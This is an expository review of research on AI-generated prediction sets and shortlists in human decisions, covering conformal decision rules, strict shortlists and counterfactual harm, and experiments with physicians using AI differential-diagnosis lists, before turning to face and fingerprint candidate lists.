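One of their examples uses chest X-rays, with a table of losses for each combination of condition and treatment. Suppose the set contains only "normal". If the patient is healthy, doing nothing has a loss of 0 and further testing has a loss of 6. If the patient is ill, doing nothing can have a loss of 100, while testing has a loss of at most 3. The max-min rule uses only the losses for "normal", so it recommends doing nothing. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, doing nothing scores 100α, where α is the error rate, and testing scores 6. At an error rate of 5%, doing nothing is still better (5 against 6), but at 10% the doctor should order the test (10 against 6).

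They tested the rule by letting software choose treatments for a large collection of X-rays. When severe mistakes were heavily penalized, their method nearly eliminated the worst ones, while losses under Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply as the permitted error rate increased. Acting on calibrated probabilities still gave the lowest average loss when mistakes were penalized less, but it led to many more of the worst mistakes. So the results support part of the critique. People who want the best average result and have reliable probabilities have little reason to prefer a set.

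With these replies, a person can work out how to act on a set once someone has specified how serious every possible mistake would be. Neither experiment shows whether people would follow the rules. Wang and Dobriban's rule, like the max-min rule, also cannot choose between two labels when all errors are equally serious. Researchers are still working on the foundations. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) examines what kind of guarantee is needed to justify the max-min rule when the outcome depends on the action chosen. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites Hullman and colleagues for the view that a gap remains between progress in conformal methods and their practical impact.

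Both rules also depend on the stated coverage being accurate, which is least certain for unfamiliar cases. Designers can sometimes correct the coverage as they go. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a method that kept adjusting its sets stayed close to the target coverage when conditions changed, while a fixed method drifted away and did not recover. But this requires learning the right answer soon after each decision, which often does not happen, as Hullman notes in her post about the image experiment.

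## Requiring people to choose from the AI's shortlist

In most of the experiments so far, people could ignore the AI's list and give their own answer. In a stricter design, the AI narrows the possible answers to a shortlist, usually by conformal prediction, and the person must pick from it. If a volunteer is sure that a photograph shows a badger but the list contains only "coyote" and "wolf", they have to choose one of those two.

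Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany have found that requiring people to choose from an AI's shortlist can make them more accurate on average.

### Strict and lenient lists

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared two versions of the same lists. In the strict version, people could choose only from the list, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and pick a category not on it.

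The researchers recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 everyday categories, such as airplane, bear or bottle, and was distorted enough that people sometimes failed to recognise it. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier's top answer.

The study covered every list that conformal prediction could produce with this classifier and its 120 calibration photographs, about 16 lists per photograph. This let the researchers estimate people's accuracy at each permitted error rate, from short lists that often omit the right answer to long ones that rarely do. People were more accurate with the strict version at every error rate that gave competitive results. At very high error rates, the two versions gave similar accuracy because many lists were empty, and both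 versions then let people choose from all 16 categories.

### Why removing the "Other" option helped

When a strict list lacks the right answer, the person is certain to be wrong. Surprisingly, people did worse with the lenient version, even though it gives them a chance to get those cases right.

Suppose the AI's shortlists contain the right answer for 95 of 100 photographs, and people who must choose from the list get 88 right. If they can also choose "Other", they might find the right answer in 2 of the 5 cases where the list missed it, but reject the list in 4 of the 88 cases they would have got right. Their total would fall to 86. Lists that contain the right answer are 19 times as common as lists that don't, so people need to be very good at telling the two apart for the "Other" option to help.

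Something like this probably happened in the experiment. People can never be right when a strict list misses the answer, so the whole advantage of strict lists must come from cases where the right answer was listed. People with the "Other" option must have done worse on those cases, losing more correct answers there than they gained when the list missed the answer.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez make a less direct comparison. With lenient lists, which let people choose answers outside the list, people got fewer cases right when the list lacked the right answer than they got wrong when the list included it. But those mistakes include wrong choices from the list, which people could also have made with a strict list. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many mistakes came from leaving the list.

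Strict lists also keep their advantage only if they rarely omit the right answer. For one group of corrupted photographs in the earlier experiment, only 20% of the ten-label lists included the right answer. A strict rule would have limited people to 20% accuracy, below the 30% they reached when they could choose labels outside the list.

### Are shorter lists always easier?

Designers of a strict system must choose the permitted error rate, which determines how long the lists are. To find the best rate, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that removing wrong answers from a list that contains the right one never makes the choice harder. They call this assumption monotonicity.

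The assumption has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one, interventional monotonicity, holds if people are, on average, at least as likely to pick the right answer from the shorter list. The stronger one, counterfactual monotonicity, applies to a single person on a single occasion. If a volunteer correctly picks "wolf" from a list of six, the same volunteer would also have picked it from any shorter version that included it. It follows that a volunteer who misses "wolf" on a shortened list of three would also have missed it on the full six.

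Experiments can test the weaker version. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez grouped the photographs by how often people got them right. In the three harder groups, people were more accurate with shorter lists. On easier photographs, people were nearly always right whatever the length of the list, which left little to test. A later analysis of the same data by their research group found a similar pattern within single categories, such as bottles and ovens.

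No experiment can test the stronger assumption directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. The indirect evidence comes from a search method that relies on the assumption. With 120 calibration photographs, there are up to 120 error rates to compare, and an ordinary search would need at least one human answer for each. Under the stronger assumption, one answer counts for many error rates. For example, a success with a list of six also counts as a success with every shorter list that contains the right answer. The method always tests the middle of the remaining range, so it needs only about seven answers to learn something about all 120 error rates.

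This method found good error rates faster than the same search without the assumption. The researchers take this as a sign that the assumption may hold for these photographs. However, they also shuffled people's results so that success no longer depended on the length of the list, and one version of the method still chose an error rate that gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best possible. If the method does fairly well even when the assumption is badly wrong, its good performance is weak evidence that the assumption is right.

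### People who would have been right alone

Average accuracy can rise even though some people do worse. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study what they call counterfactual harm, where a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system.

Under the stronger monotonicity assumption, someone who could find the right answer among all 16 categories could also find it on a shorter list that includes it. The shortlist therefore causes harm only when it omits the right answer and the person would have been right alone.

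Here is an invented example with 100 photographs, in which people working alone are right 76 times:

| Display | Lists that miss the right answer | Right alone, wrong with the list | Wrong alone, right with the list | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | – | – | – | 76 |
| Long lists | 1 | 1 | 7 | 82 |
| Short lists | 5 | 3 | 15 | 88 |
| One answer | 15 | 9 | 18 | 85 |

Short lists give more right answers and cause less harm than a single compulsory answer. Long lists cause even less harm but give fewer right answers than short lists. An organisation that accepts harm in at most 1 case in 100 would have to use the long lists and give up six right answers.

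Straitouri and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with real photographs. They took 32,431 answers that 145 people had given without help and calculated how often lists from five classifiers would have caused harm. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. On the most distorted photographs in the analysis, the most accurate lists caused harm in more than 1% of cases, though apparently not much more. On clearer photographs there was hardly any trade-off.

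Most of the accuracy figures in this analysis come from simulated choices, which the researchers based on how often people working alone confuse one category with another. For one classifier, they could instead use real choices from the experiment with strict lists. Real accuracy differed somewhat from simulated accuracy but followed the same trend.

Because this estimate of harm requires only people's unaided answers, designers can make it before anyone uses the system. They can also set a limit on harm and look for the shortest lists that satisfy this condition:

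(harmed calibration cases + 1) ÷ (all calibration cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 120 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, up to five harmed cases are acceptable, because (5 + 1) ÷ (120 + 1) is just under 5%. With a limit of 1%, even one harmed case is too many. Designers with a small calibration set therefore have to use longer lists than they may need.

This guarantee depends on the stronger monotonicity assumption, which nobody can test. Designers who rely only on the weaker version can still calculate a range for the harm. The lower end is the same estimate as before, and the upper end adds every case in which the person was wrong without the list and the right answer was on it. For the short lists in the example, the range would run from 3 harmed cases to 25. Straitouri and colleagues also found that the range was often wide.

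They treat all mistakes as equally serious and limit only the average harm. A system could therefore meet its limit overall and still cause much more harm in decisions about one group of people than about another.

### When a shortlist can beat both the person and the AI

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) studied shortlists mathematically in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*. In their model, an AI ranks n options and passes its top k to a person, who must pick one of them. The AI effectively decides alone when k is 1, the person decides alone when k is n, and both contribute when k is in between.

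The person and the AI each have their own ranking of the options, which is an imperfect copy of the true order. Donahue and colleagues analyse the Mallows model most fully. In this model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−φd), where d is the number of pairs of options in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. A higher φ makes bad rankings rarer.

With three options and φ equal to 1 for both the person and the AI, the formula gives each of them a 66.5% chance of picking the best option alone. If the AI shortlists its top two, the best option is among them 91% of the time, and the person then picks it in about 76% of those cases. Together they pick the best option 69.3% of the time, which is better than either does alone.

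An example with three options, A (the best), B and C (the worst), shows why. If the AI ranks them C, A, B and the person ranks them correctly, the AI alone would choose C, but the person picks A from the shortlist. Swapping A and C in both rankings reverses the result. The AI then ranks the options A, C, B and the person ranks them C, B, A, so the person picks C when the AI alone would have chosen A.

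Donahue and colleagues prove that every rescue has exactly one spoiled decision as its counterpart in this way, so whether the shortlist helps depends on which of the two is more likely. In the example, the rescue involves two wrongly ordered pairs across both rankings and the spoiled decision involves four, so the rescue is about seven times as likely when φ is 1. They prove that rescues are more likely overall whenever the person and the AI are equally accurate and the list has two options. They also ran simulations, some with a different standard model of ranking errors, and again found that a shortlist could beat both the person and the AI.

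A shortlist is less useful when the AI is clearly better than the person. If φ is 1.3 for the AI and 1 for the person, the AI alone is right about 74% of the time, but a person choosing from the AI's list of two is right only 71% of the time. If the values are swapped, the two together are right just over 74% of the time, very slightly more than the person alone. The person's accuracy matters more because the person makes the final choice.

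These results assume that people judge the options independently of the AI's ranking. Donahue and colleagues also considered anchoring, in which the AI's order shifts the person's own. In the most extreme case, the person treats the AI's order as the true one and departs from it only by random error. They prove that the result then reverses, and the person and AI together always do worse than the AI alone, whatever their accuracy and however long the shortlist, as long as it omits at least one option. This is because the person still sometimes overrules the AI but has no independent information about when to do so. In the example with three options, their joint success rate would fall from 69% to 55%.

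In simulations with five options and weaker anchoring, a shortlist could still help if the anchoring was slight or the list was short. This is a reason to hide the AI's order or to ask people for their own view first. Neither would help much if the person and the AI rely on the same information and so tend to make the same mistakes.

The AI's highest-ranked options do not always make the best shortlist. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, restated here with animals. A well-calibrated AI gives a photograph a 40% chance of showing a coyote, 35% a wolf and 25% a fox. The person never confuses wolves with foxes, but mistakes either of them for a coyote 40% of the time. When the animal is a coyote, the person guesses at random.

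With all three animals on the list, the person is right 49% of the time. With only "wolf, fox", accuracy rises to 60%, even though the list leaves out coyote, the most likely animal. The person now gets every wolf and fox right and every coyote wrong. The shorter list also causes counterfactual harm, because about 13% of all cases are coyotes that the person would have recognised with the full list.

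De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is computationally intractable in general. They propose a quicker method that builds lists one entry at a time, using data on which answers people tend to confuse. In simulations, its lists were close to the best possible and better than those from conformal prediction.

### A shortlist of actions in a wildfire game

The German group has since applied the strict rule to a task in which each decision affects the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,600 people through Prolific to each play ten rounds of a forest-fire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At every step, the player chose one burning tile to extinguish, while fire could spread from the others.

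An AI trained on the game scored each burning tile, and players could choose only tiles with scores close to the best score. The researchers varied how close a score had to be, from so strict that the AI almost always made the choice to so loose that players could choose any burning tile.

At the best of roughly 40 settings, players did about 30% better than people who could choose any tile, and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. Performance depended on how many tiles caught fire, so roughly 30% and 2.3% fewer tiles burned.

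Most of the 30% improvement must have come from the AI, which was much better at the game than people were. The 2.3% is more interesting because it suggests that people added something to what the AI could do alone. But that figure is the best of 40 results, so it probably overstates the benefit. The researchers also pooled the games from a narrow range of settings and found that players did significantly better than the AI (p = 0.01). They seem to have picked that range because it surrounded the best result, so this finding may be inflated too.

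If the advantage over the AI is real, it may come from varying the length of the shortlist. In Donahue and colleagues' model, the person always gets the same number of options, even when the AI assigns high confidence to its first choice. In the wildfire game, players had little or no choice when one tile scored far above the others, and more choice when several tiles scored about the same. This gave them fewer opportunities to overrule the AI when it was most likely to be right.

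The experiment shows that narrowing people's choices can be better than giving them no help, but not that a compulsory shortlist is better than advice, because no group could see the AI's preferred tiles and still choose others. The researchers call the game a toy task and call for studies of real decisions.

### The loss of human agency

The main objection to strict shortlists is that people can't overrule the AI. If the list has only one entry, the AI has made the decision and the person only confirms it. If the list omits the right answer, a person who knows that answer must choose one they believe is wrong, and others may still hold them responsible for the mistake.

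Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reply that the freedom to choose outside the list helps only if people know when to use it, and researchers have struggled to teach people when to trust an AI's advice. They also point out that experts already accept such limits. Some aircraft, for example, automatically prevent pilots from taking certain actions.

Their experiment supports the first point, at least for everyday photographs. The comparison with pilots is less convincing, because an aircraft system is meant to block dangerous actions, while a shortlist blocks answers that a classifier rates as unlikely. Designers know in advance that some of those answers will be right. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also describe such limits as applying "under normal operation". A strict shortlist would need a similar exception for unusual cases, where it is most likely to miss the right answer, and another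 for overseers, who must sometimes reject every option.

Specialists might make better use of an "Other" option than the people in the experiment, who had only a photograph of each object to go on. A doctor who has spoken to a patient may have information that the AI lacks, and so be better at noticing when the right diagnosis is missing from the shortlist. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with doctors and other specialists but warn that these would be expensive, as their own study cost £7,150 without any specialists.

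*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the strict rule to several experts, each of whom must choose from the AI's list.

Another approach gives people more say in what goes on the list. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the person proposes a list and the AI then edits it, using one cutoff for removing the person's answers and another for adding its own. For example, it might remove an animal the person suggested only if its probability is below 5%, and add a new one only if its probability is above 30%. Designers can separately limit how often the AI removes a right answer the person listed and how often it fails to add one the person missed.

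The researchers tested this method on images, numerical predictions and written medical cases. Compared with the person's or the AI's own lists, the edited lists could contain the right answer more often, be shorter, or both. The researchers measured only the lists, so these tests do not show how well people would choose from them.

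## Lists of possible diagnoses for physicians

Physicians made lists of possible diagnoses long before AI systems did. Such a list, usually ordered from most to least likely, is called a differential diagnosis. When a patient arrives with sudden chest pain, a physician may suspect a heart attack but also consider a torn aorta or a blood clot in the lung, and order tests to tell them apart. An AI system's list could remind the physician of an illness they had overlooked, or draw them towards illnesses the patient doesn't have.

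*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 22 physicians at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. They all read the same 16 written cases, which an automated interview system had produced from real patients' answers. They had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses. Eleven of them, chosen at random, also saw an AI system's ten most likely diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis.

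Overall, physicians who saw the list were right about as often as those who did not (57.4% and 56.3% of cases). The study was small, so its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 12. That range is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats each physician's 16 answers as if they came from 16 different people.

The researchers chose the 16 cases so that the AI's list included the right diagnosis in eight and missed it in the other eight.

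| Cases | Physicians with the list | Physicians without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the AI's list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis missing from the AI's list | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are in the expected direction, and they nearly cancel out. (The paper's totals imply 73.9% instead of 72.7%, which would bring them even closer to canceling out.) If the differences are real, the value of the list depends mainly on how often it is right. With 90% coverage, the same differences would raise accuracy by 8 or 9 points. That assumes physicians would respond to a better AI as they did to this one, but they might trust it more and so be misled more easily when it was wrong.

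When the AI's list included the correct diagnosis, physicians still left it out of their own three diagnoses in 14 of 88 answers. In 26 of all 176 answers, every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one from the AI's list. This happened in 25% of the interns' answers, 12.5% of the residents' and 9.4% of the attending physicians', though the group included only three interns. *Do as AI say* (2021) reports that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a person.

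### How the list changed what physicians wrote

The same team examined individual diagnoses in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021). Of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw the AI's list, 70.2% were also on that list. The figure was 55.1% even for physicians who had not seen it, because they and the AI often listed the same common illnesses. The 15-point difference suggests that the list changed about two diagnoses in every five cases. These changes hardly affected accuracy.

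The AI's list had the weakest effect on the diagnosis that physicians considered most likely:

| Physician's diagnosis | On the AI's list, for physicians who saw it | On the AI's list, for physicians who did not |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Second | 67.1% | 49.4% |
| Third | 61.7% | 43.1% |

Most of the residents and attending physicians said they made their own diagnoses before checking the AI's list, while most of the interns said they looked at the list soon after reading the case. For attending physicians, the list raised the share of matching diagnoses by less than 10 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. This fits the idea that forming a view first protects people from anchoring on the order of an AI's list. But attending physicians also know more medicine, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use the list in a particular way.

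Physicians could partly tell when the list was wrong. When it lacked the right diagnosis, fewer of their own diagnoses were on the list. Even then, 56% were, about 15 percentage points more than among physicians who had not seen it. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it before the experiment.

### Why longer answers score better

Counting a case as correct when any of three diagnoses is right rewards physicians for listing more. Suppose a physician accurately estimates that a patient has a 50% chance of a heart attack, a 20% chance of a torn aorta and a 10% chance of a clot in the lung. Over many such patients, the physician would score 50% by listing only the first diagnosis, 70% by listing the first two and 80% by listing all three, even though the physician's knowledge is the same each time.

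An AI list could therefore raise this score, known as top-3 accuracy, just by encouraging physicians to fill in the empty lines. That did not happen at Dokkyo, where physicians in both groups wrote nearly three diagnoses per case. Differences in list length can also distort comparisons between physicians and AI systems. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), physicians listed 5.4 diagnoses on average, while the AI gave ten.

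Top-3 accuracy can also hide harm. In a study described below, one radiologist correctly ranked a benign liver growth first when working alone, but moved it to second place after consulting an AI. The answer was still correct under top-3 scoring.

Scoring the whole list still makes sense because a physician who has not yet ordered tests only has to consider the right diagnosis seriously enough to test for it. But every extra diagnosis can lead to an unnecessary test, which top-3 accuracy does not measure. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first diagnosis, so a physician who ranks the right illness second gets no credit, even if they order the test that finds it.

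### Better first diagnoses or better lists?

In *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of accuracy with real patients. At two Korean hospitals, 18 trainee doctors examined people with possible skin cancer and listed up to three diagnoses. For 144 cases, they then uploaded a photograph, saw an AI system's three most likely diagnoses and a cancer risk score, and could revise their lists. For another 141 cases, they only looked at the photographs again.

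With the AI's help, the trainees' first diagnosis was right in 58.3% of cases, up from 46.5%. They changed their first diagnosis in 41 cases, and the new one was right in 29 and wrong in 12. Since the net gain was 17 cases, all 12 of these wrong diagnoses must have replaced right ones. The trainees therefore corrected 29 of their 77 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 12 of their 67 right ones. This is a good result, given that the AI's own top diagnosis was right in only 53.5% of cases.

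Some of the improvement probably came from taking a second look. Trainees who only reviewed the photographs improved from 46.1% to 51.8%, and the final difference between the two groups was not significant. The groups also differed in other ways, and the least experienced doctors saw more of the patients in the AI group. After seeing the AI's suggestions, trainees became better at recognising harmless growths but not at finding cancer. Among the 23 patients with cancer, the trainees' first diagnosis was a cancer for 18 before they saw the suggestions and for 17 afterwards.

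Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues (2024), in *The virtual reference radiologist*, found less benefit. Six radiology residents in Germany each read 40 sets of medical images, first alone and then with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 could not view the images in this 2023 experiment, so the residents had to describe what they saw, and it could not point out anything they had overlooked. They mostly asked it for possible diagnoses. Top-3 accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3% and top-1 accuracy from 64.2% to 67.9%, but neither increase was statistically significant. The residents corrected a wrong answer in 12 readings and abandoned a right one in 4.

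*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system that follows the conversation between doctor and patient. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI. In 140 of these, chosen at random, a second AI displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with short reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, top-3 accuracy was 74.6% with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a significant difference. Top-1 accuracy was 57.0% with the copilot and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not significant.

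The copilot's advantage doesn't seem to come from longer answers, at least not from physicians adding a third diagnosis. It was 12.8 points when only the first two diagnoses counted, about the same as with all three. But the copilot also suggested questions, so its list of diagnoses may not account for the whole advantage. The physicians without it could not look anything up, which favored the copilot in the comparison. The three researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the copilot.

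The copilot appeared to help most in the hardest cases, where physicians did 44 points better with it, while in the easiest cases they did 8 points worse. This pattern is probably exaggerated, because each case's difficulty was judged by how physicians had done on it without the copilot, in only about three consultations. A case that went badly by chance would count as hard, and the copilot would seem to have helped with it.

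McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 20 experienced American physicians 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, two physicians each listed three to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using internet searches and other standard resources. The other could use the same resources and AMIE, a Google language model trained for medical questions, which they could ask for its ten most likely diagnoses. This comparison is stricter than one with no help, because it shows what the AI adds to resources physicians already have.

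| Study | Comparison | First diagnosis right | Any listed diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Before and after AI help | 46.5% and 58.3% | 54.9% and 71.5% (up to 3) |
| Siepmann and colleagues | Before and after AI help | 64.2% and 67.9% | 75.4% and 78.3% (up to 3) |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Without and with AI help | 47.8% and 57.0% | 62.3% and 74.6% (up to 3) |
| McDuff and colleagues | With search and with AI | 24.3% and 25.2% | 44.5% and 51.8% (up to 10) |

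Compared with searching, AMIE helped physicians put the right diagnosis somewhere on their lists but hardly helped them put it first. Their lists were also longer, averaging 7.6 diagnoses with AMIE, 6.9 with searching and 6.4 with no help. Length can explain only part of the improvement, because the illnesses were rare and puzzling, and a diagnosis added at random would seldom have been right. Specialists who knew the full cases also rated the lists made with AMIE more appropriate, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.80.

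AMIE alone did better than the physicians who used it. Its list included the right diagnosis in 59.1% of cases and put it first in 29.2%. AMIE's lists were longer, but this doesn't explain the difference, because its accuracy was about the same when the researchers cut each list to the length of the physician's. In interviews, physicians described discarding suggestions they considered wrong or irrelevant. They also tended to stick with their original diagnoses, which they had written down before they saw AMIE's.

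All these AI systems are now old, including the copilot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o in the spring of 2025. Current systems are right more often and many can view images, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. How physicians respond to right and wrong suggestions may change more slowly.

### One answer, a list or a set of probabilities

None of these studies compared a list with a single suggestion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two on radiology cases. Physicians who saw a language model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those who had no advice, and physicians who saw a list of five diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant. The figure for the list also gives credit if any of five diagnoses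 was correct. Counting only the first would lower accuracy with the list to 65%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a list is better than one answer, but it was too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either.

An earlier and larger experiment compared other displays. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. They looked at photographs of skin lesions and chose one of seven diagnoses. They then saw one of four kinds of help and could change their minds:

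- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses;
- the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant;
- similar photographs with known diagnoses, found by the AI;
- the share of human raters who had chosen each diagnosis in an earlier study.

The AI's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The human raters' choices, shown in the same form, also helped, but the probability of malignancy and the similar photographs did not. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the type of help should suit the task. A single percentage for malignancy might help someone decide whether to take a tissue sample, but it cannot distinguish between three kinds of malignant lesion. With the similar photographs, people had to work out the diagnosis themselves. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds on this display, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and used it less as the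 experiment went on.

The seven probabilities helped people, but it is unclear whether seeing several candidates contributed, because nobody saw the AI's top diagnosis alone. The AI alone was right about 78% of the time when each diagnosis counted equally, so people could have done as well by always accepting its first answer. When they changed their minds, they nearly always switched to that answer.

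The lower-ranked diagnoses may also have reassured people that their own answers were reasonable. People who disagreed with the AI and kept their own diagnosis had usually chosen one that the AI ranked second or third. People who disagreed were also less likely to switch when the AI gave their diagnosis almost as high a probability as its first choice. A single suggestion would not have shown how the AI rated their diagnosis, so every disagreement could have looked equally serious. The researchers do not report how often people were right to keep their own answer in these cases.

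Showing people the probabilities of all seven diagnoses does not protect them from a faulty AI when they mostly follow the top entry. In a second experiment with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the AI's output so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. The screen still showed all seven diagnoses, including the correct one. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5 points with normal output and a loss of 6.3 points with altered output. People at every level of experience did worse with the altered output.

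The researchers also tested whether the probabilities would change treatment as well as diagnosis. Eleven dermatologists and residents reconsidered lesions they had diagnosed in person months earlier, without being told they had seen them before. They changed 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions from removal to monitoring, and did not choose monitoring alone for more malignant lesions than before. The sample is small, but unlike top-3 accuracy, this result shows a consequence for patients.

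A newer AI system produced similar results with the same kind of display. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), the accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80% when they saw the AI's probabilities for several diagnoses. The AI alone reached 81%. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 points and the most skilled gained 6.

A language model's candidate diagnoses may be the most useful part of its output when physicians lack specialist knowledge. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease in three attempts. Their scores improved significantly after they saw the model's candidate diagnoses, but the third attempt was not significantly better than the second. The differences between specialists and less experienced physicians also disappeared. However,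 five cases are too few to show how this would work for rare diseases in general.

### How sure physicians were

Many of these studies cannot show whether lists make physicians overconfident. The Dokkyo researchers, Kim and colleagues, and Cusacovich and colleagues did not measure confidence. McDuff and colleagues report only that physicians said in interviews they felt more confident in their lists after using AMIE. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from how quickly people gave their first answers, which does not show whether the AI's probabilities made anyone more confident. By that measure, confident specialists gained nothing from the probabilities, while unsure ones gained 13 points.

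The radiology experiment is the clearest case of confidence rising more than accuracy. Across the four types of image, the residents' average confidence rose significantly, from about 3.1 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. On X-rays, they were less accurate with GPT-4's help, yet their confidence rose from 3.2 to 3.7. Confidence rose from about 3.0 to 3.8 among first-year residents and from 3.3 to 4.0 among those with one to four years of experience, but stayed at 2.9 among the most experienced. However, everyone used GPT-4 on the second reading, so some of the increase may have come from seeing the images again.

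In other studies, confidence and accuracy rose together. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who used a language model included the right diagnosis among their top five in 91.2% of cases, compared with 47.1% for students limited to ordinary resources such as Google. Their average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0, while the other group's was 6.1. Given the large difference in accuracy, the extra confidence seems justified. The students with the model also spent about eight and a half minutes on each case, compared with five for the others. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, describes a separate test of the newer dermatology system, in which clinicians' top-3 accuracy rose from 54% to 63.4% and their average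 confidence from 2.17 to 2.42.

An overall average can still hide misplaced confidence in the cases where the AI is wrong. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) examined those cases separately in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 259 Swedish physicians and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums and asked whether each eardrum was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind it. Participants then saw the photographs again with invented AI probabilities, so the researchers could choose when the "AI" was wrong. The diagnosis with the highest probability was marked as the AI's answer, so the display worked much like a single suggestion with a score.

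| | AI right (18 photographs) | AI wrong (3 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 67% | 41% |
| Accuracy with advice | 83% | 25% |
| Confidence without advice (1 to 6) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Confidence with advice (1 to 6) | 4.3 | 3.2 |

People were as confident with wrong advice as without it, when they should have been less confident because their answers were now wrong much more often. The researchers measured confidence on a six-point scale, so the calibration gap can't be calculated in percentage points, but the change is clearly towards overconfidence in these cases. People's confidence also distinguished somewhat better between the two groups of photographs, with a difference of 1.1 points with advice and 0.8 without, so a supervisor who rechecked the least confident diagnoses would still have found many of the AI's mistakes. That might not hold elsewhere, because only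 three photographs came with wrong advice and all of them were hard.

In the paper's count of individual decisions, people who had been right abandoned the right answer 54% of the time when the AI was wrong. People who had been wrong switched to the right answer 51% of the time when the AI was right. They were therefore no better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. Overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, because the AI was right six times as often as it was wrong.

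The incorrect suggestions seem to have misled the most experienced physicians, although Hedman and colleagues write that this group was not misled. On the three photographs with wrong advice, the accuracy of people with at least 11 years of experience fell from 56% to 36%, a larger drop than in any other group. They still did better than everyone else on those photographs, but only because their accuracy was higher to begin with.

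Wrong advice lowered these physicians' and students' accuracy by 16 points, compared with 8 points for the physicians at Dokkyo when the AI's list lacked the right diagnosis. But the Dokkyo physicians could write three diagnoses and needed only one to be right, so they could follow the AI and still keep their own idea. The eardrum task allowed only one answer. The smaller drop at Dokkyo therefore doesn't show that a wrong list misleads people less than a wrong single answer.

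Clinicians' confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) either. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Their average confidence was 1.33 with the tool and 1.09 without it. The paper reports this increase as significant, although the p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

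Telling physicians when an AI's prediction is uncertain may not be enough to fix this. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), adding explanations to an AI's diagnoses raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. The display also showed how certain the AI's prediction was, but clinicians were almost as confident in their own diagnoses when it was uncertain (7.69 on average) as when it was certain (7.82).

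## Candidate lists in face and fingerprint searches

In a face or fingerprint search, an analyst submits a photograph or print from an unknown person, and software returns the most similar records in a database as a candidate list, usually in ranked order. The analyst then decides whether any candidate is the same person. If the database has no record of that person, the right answer is "none of these". In the diagnosis experiments, by contrast, every case had a right diagnosis, even when the AI's list left it out.

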